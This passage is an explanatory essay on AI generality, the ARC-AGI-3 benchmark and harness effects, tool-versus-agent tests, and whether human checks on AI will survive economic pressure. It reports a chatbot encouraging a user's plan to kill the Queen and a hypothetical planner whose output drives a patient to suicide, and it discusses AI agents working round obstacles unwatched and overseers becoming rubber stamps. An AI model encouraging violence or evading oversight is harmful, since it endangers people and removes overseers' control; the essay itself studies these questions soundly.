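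Astral Codex Ten takes this as a reason not to treat "narrow" and "general" as two different kinds of thing. A formula that decides on parole from a prisoner's age and offence is narrower than AlphaZero, because asking it to play chess makes no sense. An AI that DeepMind trained on a variety of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world is broader. It came up with decent strategies for hide-and-seek and capture-the-flag at the first attempt, though nobody had taught it either game. The post predicts a gradual progression, through systems that can learn to write and draw, to ones that can learn whole careers. If that is right, it is more useful to ask which tasks a system can take on, and how much new training each one needs, than whether it is general.

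People have limits too, as Chollet's example of the longest route showed. AI Myths also reports his view that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably fail miserably. So a machine as general as a person would still be unable to do many tasks.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to put this on a grid in *Levels of AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine with roughly the breadth of a person. The rows of the grid show how well a system performs, and the columns show whether it does so on a limited set of tasks or on a wide range of mental ones. These are some of the examples they gave in 2023:

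| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through a website |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
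| 4. Virtuoso | At least the top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

Morris and colleagues put the calculator in the bottom row of their grid, although it beats everyone at arithmetic, because they did not count it as AI. That label avoids the calculator objection, whereas Bostrom's definition answers it. The grid also puts AlphaZero in the same cell as AlphaFold, because two columns cannot show that AlphaZero learned several games with one method while AlphaFold predicts protein shapes.

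The general column is now out of date. In 2023 the most impressive results came from machines built for one purpose. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that by July 2026 a general-purpose language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open for decades, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. People disagree about whether any system has reached the second general row, which requires the level of a median skilled adult on *most* mental tasks. The answer depends on which tasks one lists. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that OpenAI declared that the era of AGI had begun when it released GPT-5.6 Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, in September. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the organisation behind the test that OpenAI relied on, replied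 that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

### What one feat shows

Alan Bundy, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, has warned that people think machines that excel at one thing are more intelligent than they are. His examples include the chess computer Deep Blue, the question-answering system Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Tartan Racing, a self-driving car that won a competition in 2007. The car could not play chess, Watson could not drive, and Deep Blue could not move the pieces on a physical board. Bundy wanted designers to give AI systems a model of their own limits so that the systems could warn users when a task was beyond them. He expected the areas where AI does well to widen gradually and the gaps between them to shrink but never disappear.

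Bundy's examples no longer describe the leading systems, since one language model can write software, discuss a contract and play an unfamiliar game. His warning has held up better. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. It was better at long pieces of office work but worse at customer support for banks, scientific programming and a set of tasks weighted by economic importance. Its hallucination rate on a test of knowledge, a measure of how readily a model invents answers, fell from 92% to 51%. This is a large improvement, but a system with the self-knowledge Bundy asked for would answer "I don't know" much more often.

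People can also make the opposite mistake and infer general weakness from one failure. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking puzzle games, which puzzled OpenAI because the model could do research mathematics. Part of the explanation was outside the model.

### Games with no instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released these games in March 2026 to measure how well AI handles tasks that are new to it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* had proposed judging systems by how efficiently they learn, and the games put this into practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, describes 135 games, 110 of which it keeps private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment to work out the rules,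 guess the goal and plan a series of moves. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so knowledge of the world is little help. They also tried to make the games different from each other and from existing video games.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is 10 moves and the AI takes 20, it gets (10/20)² = 25% for that level, and if it takes 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. If an AI matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many moves on level 2 and then gets stuck, it scores (1 × 100% + 2 × 25%) / 15 = 10% for the game, although it completed two of the five levels.

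At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the paper's April revision. The Decoder, using the original version, reported a best score of 0.37%, for a Google model. A score of 0.50% means that the model made almost no progress, though because of the squaring and the weights it does not mean that the model won one game in 200. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games rests on a test in which ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted the game if at least two of them finished every level. A typical person would not finish them all, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

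Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. With the second setup at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

These results refute the claim that AI can only do what it has practised, at least for games of this size. They don't show that Astra can learn anything a person can. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize writes that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". Developers may also have trained their models on similar material, as *ARC-AGI-3* says probably happened with the foundation's two earlier tests. Those tests represent colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although it had not been given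 the code. The private games differ from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder, but a company could still generate a very large number of games in the same general style.

### Crediting the model or its equipment

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the *harness*, the outer program in the agent loop described earlier, which shows the model each new screen and carries out its moves. ARC Prize ran the same model in two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

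OpenAI had already tested such features on GPT-5.6 Sol. The foundation's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh from a record of moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but the foundation also found higher scores in its own runs of Astra. With the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

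I think the 99.9% in these runs is mostly due to the model, given what the adapter does.

The equipment supplies memory but no strategy for any of the games. A person who lost their train of thought after every move would also do badly, however good they were at puzzles. But the model's skill was much less useful without the equipment, so neither score describes the model alone. ARC Prize defends the lower score by arguing that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. That is a reasonable demand of an AGI, but the higher score better reflects what Astra can do in practice, since any developer can switch on the same features.

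Other equipment deserves more of the credit for the scores it produces. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another game. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the handcrafted strategies did not carry over to unfamiliar games, so a high score partly measures the cleverness of the people who wrote them. By contrast, the adapter raised Astra's score almost to the maximum across the whole semi-private set, as one would expect from general-purpose memory.

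Comparisons between models are misleading if the models use different harnesses. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

### Abilities, exams and paid work

Games test one part of general ability. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to cover the rest in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which takes ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence and weights them equally. A score of 100% corresponds to a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

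Both models are now old, so the separate marks will stay useful longer than the totals. Equal weights are as arbitrary here as in the toy case with sums, mazes and coins, and a total can hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. They also warn that developers can hide a model's missing memory by letting it read a very long record of what has happened so far. The summaries in OpenAI's harness are a workaround of this kind. They are evidently good enough for a puzzle game, but a job lasting months would be a harder test.

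In 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more basic objection to judging AI by tests, which is that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. An exam is a reasonable way to choose human lawyers because a person who can pass it usually has other abilities that it does not test, such as remembering what a client said last week. A language model may pass without having those abilities, so Bundy's warning applies to exams too.

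One reply is that a good test can predict useful abilities even if nobody is paid to do its tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* makes this case for the foundation's first test, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Ordinary language models did badly on it for years, until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, made rapid progress. The paper treats this as an early sign of the reasoning ability that later made AI coding tools useful. This is some evidence that the puzzles measured a real ability, though it comes from the people who made them. Such predictions also have limits, since Astra's huge gain on the games came with worse results on several kinds of practical work.

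A better reply is to test the work itself. The Vals Index sets AI agents tasks in areas such as finance, law, tax and programming, and weights each area by its share of the US economy. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race* reports that the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 68.9%, and Astra scored 63.1%. Even the best model fell short on nearly a third of the work. If a job consisted of three such tasks in a row, each with a 68.9% chance of success and nobody to correct the errors, the whole job would succeed only about 33% of the time. Many employers would still need a person to check the results.

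Even tests of practical work depend on somebody's choice of tasks. Artificial Analysis recently changed its general index to include many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. The scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, according to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny. The models themselves had presumably not changed. The old index may have overrated them, or the new one may give too much weight to what expensive American models do well, and we can't tell which from the drop alone.

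### Many narrow tools under one controller

A machine might be able to do many tasks if a program sent each one to a suitable narrow tool. A phone already holds a calculator, a chess engine, a translator and a route planner, but its owner decides which one to open. Bundy calls a design in which a program makes that choice a "Big Switch". He says researchers generally consider it inadequate because it does not combine different kinds of thinking, which people do routinely.

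How general a collection of narrow tools is depends on its controller. A controller that can only match requests to a fixed list of 20 tools can do only 20 kinds of job. If it can also pass one tool's output to the next, there are 20³ = 8,000 possible three-step sequences. Most of them will be useless, so the controller has to work out which one suits the job. If it can do this for jobs that nobody listed in advance, the whole collection is a general system in the sense used here, and most of the generality comes from the controller.

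Astra has also made its own tools. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, it could write and run programs while it played. ARC Prize reports that in a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one to predict the patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Each program was narrow, and none existed before the game began. The human testers had no such help, so the foundation treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

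AI Myths notes that Bostrom's definition allows for a superintelligence made up of many smaller intelligences rather than a single mind. Genewein and colleagues likewise include large collectives of AI agents among four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Specialists in human organisations can achieve together what none of them could do alone, as when a company builds an airliner. But somebody has to divide up the work and notice when a problem has gone to the wrong department. Bundy expected people to keep that role, coordinating narrow systems and stepping in when one met a problem it couldn't handle, but in the maze game Astra did the coordinating itself.

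## The difference between a tool and an agent

In the maze game, Astra worked out what to do and then did it. Many programs only work out what to do, and some do that better than any person. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a well-known example in his May 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He wrote it to explain why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, the research group now called MIRI. One of his objections was that the group neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

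He described Google Maps as "far more intelligent than I am" at planning routes. It scores several possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. If he doesn't like the route, he can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no reason to trick him, because it isn't trying to maximise anything by getting him to agree.

Karnofsky put the difference into two short sets of instructions.

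- A tool (1) calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data it has, and (2) displays the result to the user, along with the likely consequences and other actions that scored well.
- An agent (1) makes the same calculation and (2) carries out the action.

Suppose three routes to the airport take 25, 31 and 40 minutes. A route planner shows all three and recommends the first. A self-driving car that uses the same calculation takes the first. All the superhuman performance is in step 1, the calculation, so we can't tell from a program's skill at planning whether its programmers made step 2 a recommendation or an action. Karnofsky thought programmers could choose either for nearly all modern software. For example, Watson spoke its answers on *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed a list of candidate answers with a score for each.

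He also considered the objection that a planner may need more data, and that gathering data is itself an action. He answered that a tool can treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more if that would help. He concluded that describing such a program as "wanting" something is a category error.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), arguing that both steps are much harder than they appear. A driver can check a suggested route by looking at the map. But if Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a program recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted.

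Designers might then require plans that users can understand. To produce them, the program may have to predict how the user will react to different explanations and choose among them, which makes the display an action selected for its effects. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program only displays a result, which is that he will almost certainly die soon. He despairs and kills himself, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost.

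Step 1 can also involve more than scoring a list of options. Computer scientists took about 30 years to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves, and they had to invent new algorithms to do it. A planner that improved on their work would need to do original research and write its own programs before it could display a result.

Yudkowsky also denied that software usually waits for approval. A computer reallocates its memory automatically, and an ordinary car adjusts its fuel mix and applies stability control without the driver's approval.

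In the comments, Karnofsky replied that developers had repeatedly built good interfaces for programs whose calculations nobody could read. Google Maps doesn't think the way he does, but its map shows him what a route involves. Yudkowsky objected to arguing that because one thing is like another, it should behave similarly. He called this "reference class tennis", because there are unlimited comparisons and each player has a favourite. The economist Robin Hanson compares AI with the farming and industrial revolutions, the inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it with the steady improvement of computer chips, and they get different forecasts. Yudkowsky preferred to ask how a particular design would work. He noted that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms, and it would be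 much harder to find out why it recommended a film. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of finding out, and asked for examples of existing software where the tool approach had failed.

The complaint about comparisons applies to arguments from cars, guns and calculators too, whichever conclusion they support. But a single example can still refute a general claim. Google Maps shows that a program can plan better than people without acting on its plans, so superhuman planning alone doesn't imply agency. It doesn't show that a much more capable planner would be equally harmless, and Yudkowsky gave good reasons why such a planner isn't necessarily harmless just because it only displays its plans. Neither side showed which kind of system people would build, which depends partly on commercial and military pressure to build agents.

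Neither was describing language models, and Karnofsky's scheme only partly fits them. Engineers can keep his two steps apart, because in the agent loop the outer program executes the commands. But step 1 no longer produces a list of scored options that anyone can inspect. Finding out whether the model is choosing commands for their effects requires looking at what it does.

### Changing what an action does

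In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a behavioural test for agents. Roughly, an agent is something that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water perfectly, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

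Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. If it sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it sets off to the left, the chance is 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips to the other side with probability 0.75, the two chances swap. A mouse that has learned about the ice should then set off to the left so that it slips to the right. Switching direction would show that it was not just following a rule to go right.

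The test also separates an agent's goals from the means it uses to reach them. If someone changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

The procedure for a machine is as follows.

1. Pick an action and the outcome that it might serve.
2. Change how the action affects the outcome.
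3. Let the system find out about the change, through whatever information it can receive.
4. See whether it now follows a different rule. A new response to a new input does not count if the old rule already covered it.
5. Cut the action off from the outcome and let the system find out about that too. If it goes on adapting to changes exactly as before, it was not doing so for the sake of that outcome.

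Kenton and colleagues prove that their full method works only on the assumption that agents always choose optimally and can respond to every change. Real systems adapt to some changes and not to others, so a particular machine may count as an agent only for certain kinds of change.

### Seven machines

If a crosswind carries a machine gun's bullets to the left of the target, the gun keeps firing exactly as before. The crew sees dust rising on the left and aims further to the right, so the gun passes the test only together with its crew.

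A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heater on when the room is at 17. Kenton and colleagues imagine that somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat then fails, because it leaves the heater on as the room gets colder. However, designers who knew about the altered heater would have built the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its creation process together as an agent.

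A simple homing missile follows a swerving aircraft by applying one fixed rule, which is to turn towards the heat of the engine. Following the aircraft makes it look more like an agent, but the swerve only changes the input to the rule. If a mechanic connected the fins backwards, so that a command to turn left turned the missile right, it would keep turning away from the aircraft. A more advanced missile might measure the effect of each fin movement and correct its commands. It would then adapt to the reversed fins, but it would still fly into an aircraft that its own side had captured a minute earlier.

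A route planner fails at step 5. It shows a different route when it receives news of a road closure, but it would recalculate in the same way if the screen were broken and nobody could see the result. It also fails if we change how its display affects the driver. If he always turned the opposite way to the one shown, the planner would still show the correct route, whereas an agent that aimed to get him to the airport would show him the reverse. This agrees with Karnofsky's view of Google Maps.

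Other programs that only display things may pass the test. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content based on how many clicks it predicts. If its developers derived the predictions from data on past users' behavior, a change in how people's opinions respond to the content can change what the system recommends. The paper interprets this as goal-directed influence on people. A route planner could become like this if its developers trained it on whether drivers followed its suggestions. Yudkowsky's worry about displays is therefore justified for some programs, and the test gives a way to find out which.

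A self-driving car passes this test for some changes. Brakes take longer to stop a car on a wet road, and a driving system that measures tyre grip can leave a longer gap to the car in front. It has changed its rule because braking now has a different effect. But its engineers foresaw wet roads and wrote or trained the adjustment. If someone connected the steering backwards, the car might drive off the road, or it might detect a fault and stop.

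The chatbot is harder to classify. A language model that answers one question and has no access to other software cannot discover that its answer has an unusual effect, because it never sees the result. But the user can tell it about the effect in advance. If he explains that his father does the opposite of whatever he suggests, and asks what to say so that his father will take an umbrella, the chatbot may well propose telling his father to leave the umbrella at home. *Discovering Agents* calls humans easy to test partly because people can describe a change to them in ordinary language, and people can now do this with chatbots too.

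An AI agent can find out for itself whether its actions work. In the earlier example of a slow website, suppose the usual command for restarting the server has stopped working. The error message shows this, and the model may look for another way to restart it. If it does this for many different faults, and stops when it finds that the site has closed down and its speed no longer matters, it passes the test for that task. The ARC-AGI-3 games are close to a deliberate version of this test, because the player has to discover what the keys do in each new game. Astra's results are therefore evidence that it can choose actions by their effects, as well as solve puzzles. Evidence from less artificial work has to come from records of what AI agents do on the job.

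### Who did the adapting

Whether the thermostat passes the test depends on whether we count its designers as part of the system, and the same is true of several of the other examples. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. That seems right about where the behaviour comes from, but nearly every machine passes if we include the people who made it. The Maxim gun would pass, for example, because Hiram Maxim would have designed it differently if recoil had worked differently.

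How dangerous a system is depends partly on whether it adapts itself while running or its designers have to change it. A thermostat's designers might need months to adapt it to a new kind of heater, and their managers would know about it. An AI agent may take only seconds to find another way to restart a server, with nobody watching.

*Discovering Agents* says that a policy learned by trial and error is generally not an agent once training has finished, because it is frozen and would have to be retrained to behave differently. A language model's weights, the numbers learned in training, are also frozen while it works. The combination of model and loop still adapts in the sense that matters here if the frozen model can work out what an unfamiliar key does and then use it. One could describe the AI agent as applying one enormous fixed rule that already covers error messages, but that description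 would also fit a person over a short enough period, and it would not help anyone predict what either of them will do.

People can also disagree about what to include in the description. If we leave the cheese out of the mouse example and record only the mouse's position, the test labels the right-hand square as the mouse's goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on this choice of "frame", and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes the broader claim that agency itself does. Anyone who uses the same variables and makes the same changes should still get the same result, so the answers are not arbitrary. But two people who disagree about whether a missile is an agent may have different outcomes in mind.

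### Describing a system by its goal

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had earlier proposed a test that requires no interference with the system. They built on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The observer describes the system in two ways, either as a *device* with a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an *agent* with a goal that it pursues more or less competently. Whichever description predicted the observed behaviour better gets the higher probability. If the observer starts with no preference between them, Bayes' rule gives:

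P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the behaviour under the goal-based description, and D is its probability under the mechanical one.

They applied this to a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. In the goal-based description, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons. In the mechanical description, its next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it.

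Suppose the triangle is already facing up and the red balloon is five squares up and five to the right. The triangle moves up five times and then right five times, with nothing in the way. Under the paper's formulas, the goal-based description loses a factor of 4 because it does not specify in advance which balloon the triangle will go to, a factor of 32 because up and right were equally good for the first five moves, and a factor of 11 because it does not specify how often the triangle makes mistakes. So G is at least 1/1,408. The mechanical description does not specify in advance what the triangle does in each situation. It loses a factor of 504 over the first six moves, which include the sudden turn that it cannot explain, a factor of 20 over the next three, and a factor of 4 on the last, when the red balloon directly ahead counts as a new situation. So D = 1/40,320. The probability that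 the triangle is an agent is therefore at least 40,320 / (40,320 + 1,408), or about 97%. If the triangle had spent a long time following the walls and passing the balloons, the mechanical description would have done better.

A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain the shape of its path and the goal of reaching the ground does not. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge", since "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The neural network that proposes moves for AlphaGo is an agent even without search, because a mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

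Kenton and colleagues make two objections. If a system has only a couple of possible actions, a goal cannot shorten the description by much. And because the test is based only on what a system actually does, it may classify something as an agent if that thing's behaviour happens to be best for some outcome, as with the rock in the pipe. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) adds that Orseau and colleagues tried their method only in small grid worlds, and that under the intentional stance there is, roughly, no fact about agency beyond how well goal-based descriptions work for an observer.

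The table compares the two tests. The second column considers the system alone, without its designers or users. Except for the thermostat's, the entries in the last column are informal judgements, because nobody has computed the probabilities for the other machines.

| System | Adapts when its actions have different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | Description that predicts it better (Orseau and colleagues) |
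|---|---|---|
| Machine gun | No | Mechanical |
| Thermostat | No | Either |
| Homing missile | No if its steering rule is fixed; otherwise to a few changes | Either, or the goal if it manoeuvres in complicated ways |
| Route planner | No | Goal: the quickest route |
| Self-driving car | To changes that its engineers prepared for | Goal: arrive without a collision |
| Chatbot | Sometimes, if the user describes the change | Unclear, since its goal varies with the request |
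| AI agent | Often, within its task | Goal, as long as it stays on the task |

The tests differ most clearly on the route planner. Assuming that its goal is to find the quickest route helps predict its output, but it doesn't choose what to display in order to get anyone to the airport. Karnofsky had already written that one could fit a goal to Google Maps, as to any set of actions, without that goal driving the program. The first test is the better guide to whether a system will find a way round an obstacle, because it involves putting one in the system's way. The second is useful when nobody can safely interfere with the system.

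### The bomb and the knife

People also use "tool" and "agent" to make larger claims in public debate. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says that every previous technology was a tool in our hands, but AI is an agent. He says that people who invent an atom bomb decide which cities to bomb, whereas an AI starts to make such decisions itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay for a bookseller, he points out that Gutenberg's printing press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it. The Christian Post reports that at Davos in 2026 he compared AI to "a knife that can decide by itself" whether to cut salad or commit murder.

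Harari is right about the bomb, which cannot compare one city with another. But he overstates the contrast between AI and earlier technology, since a simple homing missile already chooses its own turns after launch. He also treats AI as a single thing. His examples include systems that decide whether a bank should give someone a loan. A program that multiplies income and debts by fixed weights decides this only as a thermostat decides to heat a room. If borrowers began to behave differently, it would keep using the same weights until the bank changed them. Harari's description fits much better when applied to an AI agent that chooses its own steps.

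When Harari made a similar statement on *The Daily Show*, Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, replied that his way of thinking was erroneous. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and that machines currently can't do these things. She writes that people who describe AI as a rival seem to transfer agency from individuals to machines, or more accurately to those who design and control the machines. She wants AI to remain a tool that serves purposes people choose.

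Part of this is a recommendation about how to build and use AI, and somebody could accept it for exactly the reasons that alarm Harari. The rest of the disagreement runs together three questions:

- Does the system select actions for their effects?
- Does it have a mind?
- Who is responsible for what it does?

Selecting actions, having a mind and being legally responsible don't always go together. A firm selects actions, such as adjusting its prices when its customers change. Few people would say it has a mind, yet courts can hold it responsible. A dog selects actions and presumably has a mind, but its owner is held responsible if it bites someone.

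Harari's comparison with the bomb is about selecting actions, and experiments like those above can show whether a particular system does that. Most of Margaryan's conditions concern the mind. Forethought is an exception if it only means comparing future actions by their predicted results, as a chess engine does. Intention and self-reflection are harder to test for, and a system could find another way to restart the server without either. When she attributes agency to the designers and controllers, she is mostly saying who is responsible. She may well be right about that, but it doesn't mean the designers chose each action.

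The law already treats responsibility as a separate matter. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that an AI agent is an actor and more than a tool, because it can book the train as well as recommend it. But the law treats AI as software or property, without legal personhood or the capacity for a guilty mind. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out in 2021 to kill the Queen with a crossbow after telling a chatbot companion about his plan. When he expressed doubt, the chatbot replied "yes, you can do it". According to Krook, a person who gave such encouragement would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason for the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

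AI agents make it harder to find a responsible person. A manufacturer normally answers for a defective product, but in 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that opens when a machine acts in ways its manufacturer could not foresee. An AI agent's developer sets its limits and its user sets its task, but neither may have predicted the step that did the harm. The agent can also hire people through a website, and they may carry out parts of its plan without understanding it. To close the gap, Krook would make users and the people whom AI agents hire liable for risks that are common knowledge, even if they intended no harm. Developers would be liable for harm to the public and for risks to society as a whole. Krook rejects holding the AI agent itself responsible as impractical. A court could use these rules to decide whom to punish after an AI agent had committed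 a crime, but they are based on the assumption that the agent can take steps that none of those people chose.

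## Whether advanced AI can be kept as a tool

The simplest way to avoid such cases would be to build no AI agents. Karnofsky proposed that a program could work out the best plan and leave people to decide whether to carry it out. The comparison with cars and calculators would then still hold for very capable AI, because a person would make every decision. Whether this could last depends on how well tools compete with agents and on what else the people who build and buy AI care about.

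The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI agents will outcompete AI tools, because people who check a machine's work slow it down and a system that can't choose its own actions will also be worse at thinking.

### The cost of a human check

Suppose a job takes ten minutes, nine for the machine's part and one for a person to check the result. If engineers make the machine 10 times faster, its part takes 0.9 minutes and the whole job takes 1.9, so the job speeds up 5.3 times. If they make it 100 times faster, the job takes 1.09 minutes, a speed-up of 9.2 times. The check still takes a minute however fast the machine becomes, so the speed-up can never exceed 10. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

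speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original time that the person takes (0.1 in this case) and s is how many times faster the machine has become.

| Speed of the machine's part | Time with the check | Speed-up with the check | Time without the check | Gain from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 10 min | 1 | 9 min | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 min | 5.3 | 0.9 min | 2.1 times |
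| 100 times faster | 1.09 min | 9.2 | 0.09 min | 12 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 1.009 min | 9.9 | 0.009 min | 112 times |

Gwern's argument depends mostly on the last column. At the start, dropping the check raises output by only 11%, and few managers would take the risk for that. Once the machine is 100 times faster, a firm that drops the check finishes each job in one-twelfth of the time taken by a rival that keeps it. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that, across the whole economy, mental tasks that still require people would become bottlenecks, which would raise the pressure to automate them too.

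The pressure to remove human overseers is greatest where a delay means losing. Gwern points out that if an overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, speeding up the program can never make those decisions more than twice as fast. He also writes that the US Air Force found it very hard to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that there were signs the pilots were becoming rubber stamps.

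In most other work, the limit can be eased. Ten people can check ten jobs in the time one person takes to check one, though the firm has to pay all ten. A firm can also check only a sample. If a person checks one job in ten and the machine is 100 times faster, the average job takes 0.19 minutes, about 53 times faster than at the start. Some answers, such as a completed sudoku, are also far easier to check than to find, but others, such as the DNA sequence in Yudkowsky's example, are not.

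The table also leaves out the time spent fixing mistakes. Suppose one job in 100 contains an error that the check would catch, and each such error takes five hours to fix. Skipping the check then leads to an average of three minutes of repairs per job, so a one-minute check is worth keeping however fast the machine is. If only one job in 1,000 contains such an error, the average falls to 0.3 minutes, and the check takes more time than it saves. So for a firm that isn't in a race, the machine's reliability matters more than its speed.

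### When checking makes things worse

Human checks can also do harm. In the human-computer chess teams described earlier, human mistakes decided more and more games as the programs improved. Gwern expects the same elsewhere. People who oversee a good machine lose their own skill, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation, until they introduce more errors than they correct.

This can happen even if the person's skill doesn't change, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a player catches half of a chess program's bad moves, but also replaces 2% of its good moves with bad ones. If the program errs on 10% of its moves, the team errs on 5% + 1.8% = 6.8%, so the player helps. If the program improves until it errs on only 1%, the team errs on 0.5% + 1.98%, or about 2.5%, and the program would do better alone. The player starts to do harm once the program's error rate falls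 below about 4%.

Chess suits Gwern's argument unusually well, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, a mistake loses only a game, and a few thousand games are enough to show whether the human is helping. When someone asks a program to negotiate a lease, there is no such score, and he is probably a better judge than the program of how much rent he would pay for a garden. He still has to say what he wants, however well the program negotiates. But a better program may make it unnecessary for him to approve each offer, and once he stops doing that, the program is no longer a tool.

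### Choosing what to look at

Gwern argues that the ability to choose actions makes a system better even at pure prediction, because learning and calculating also involve choices.

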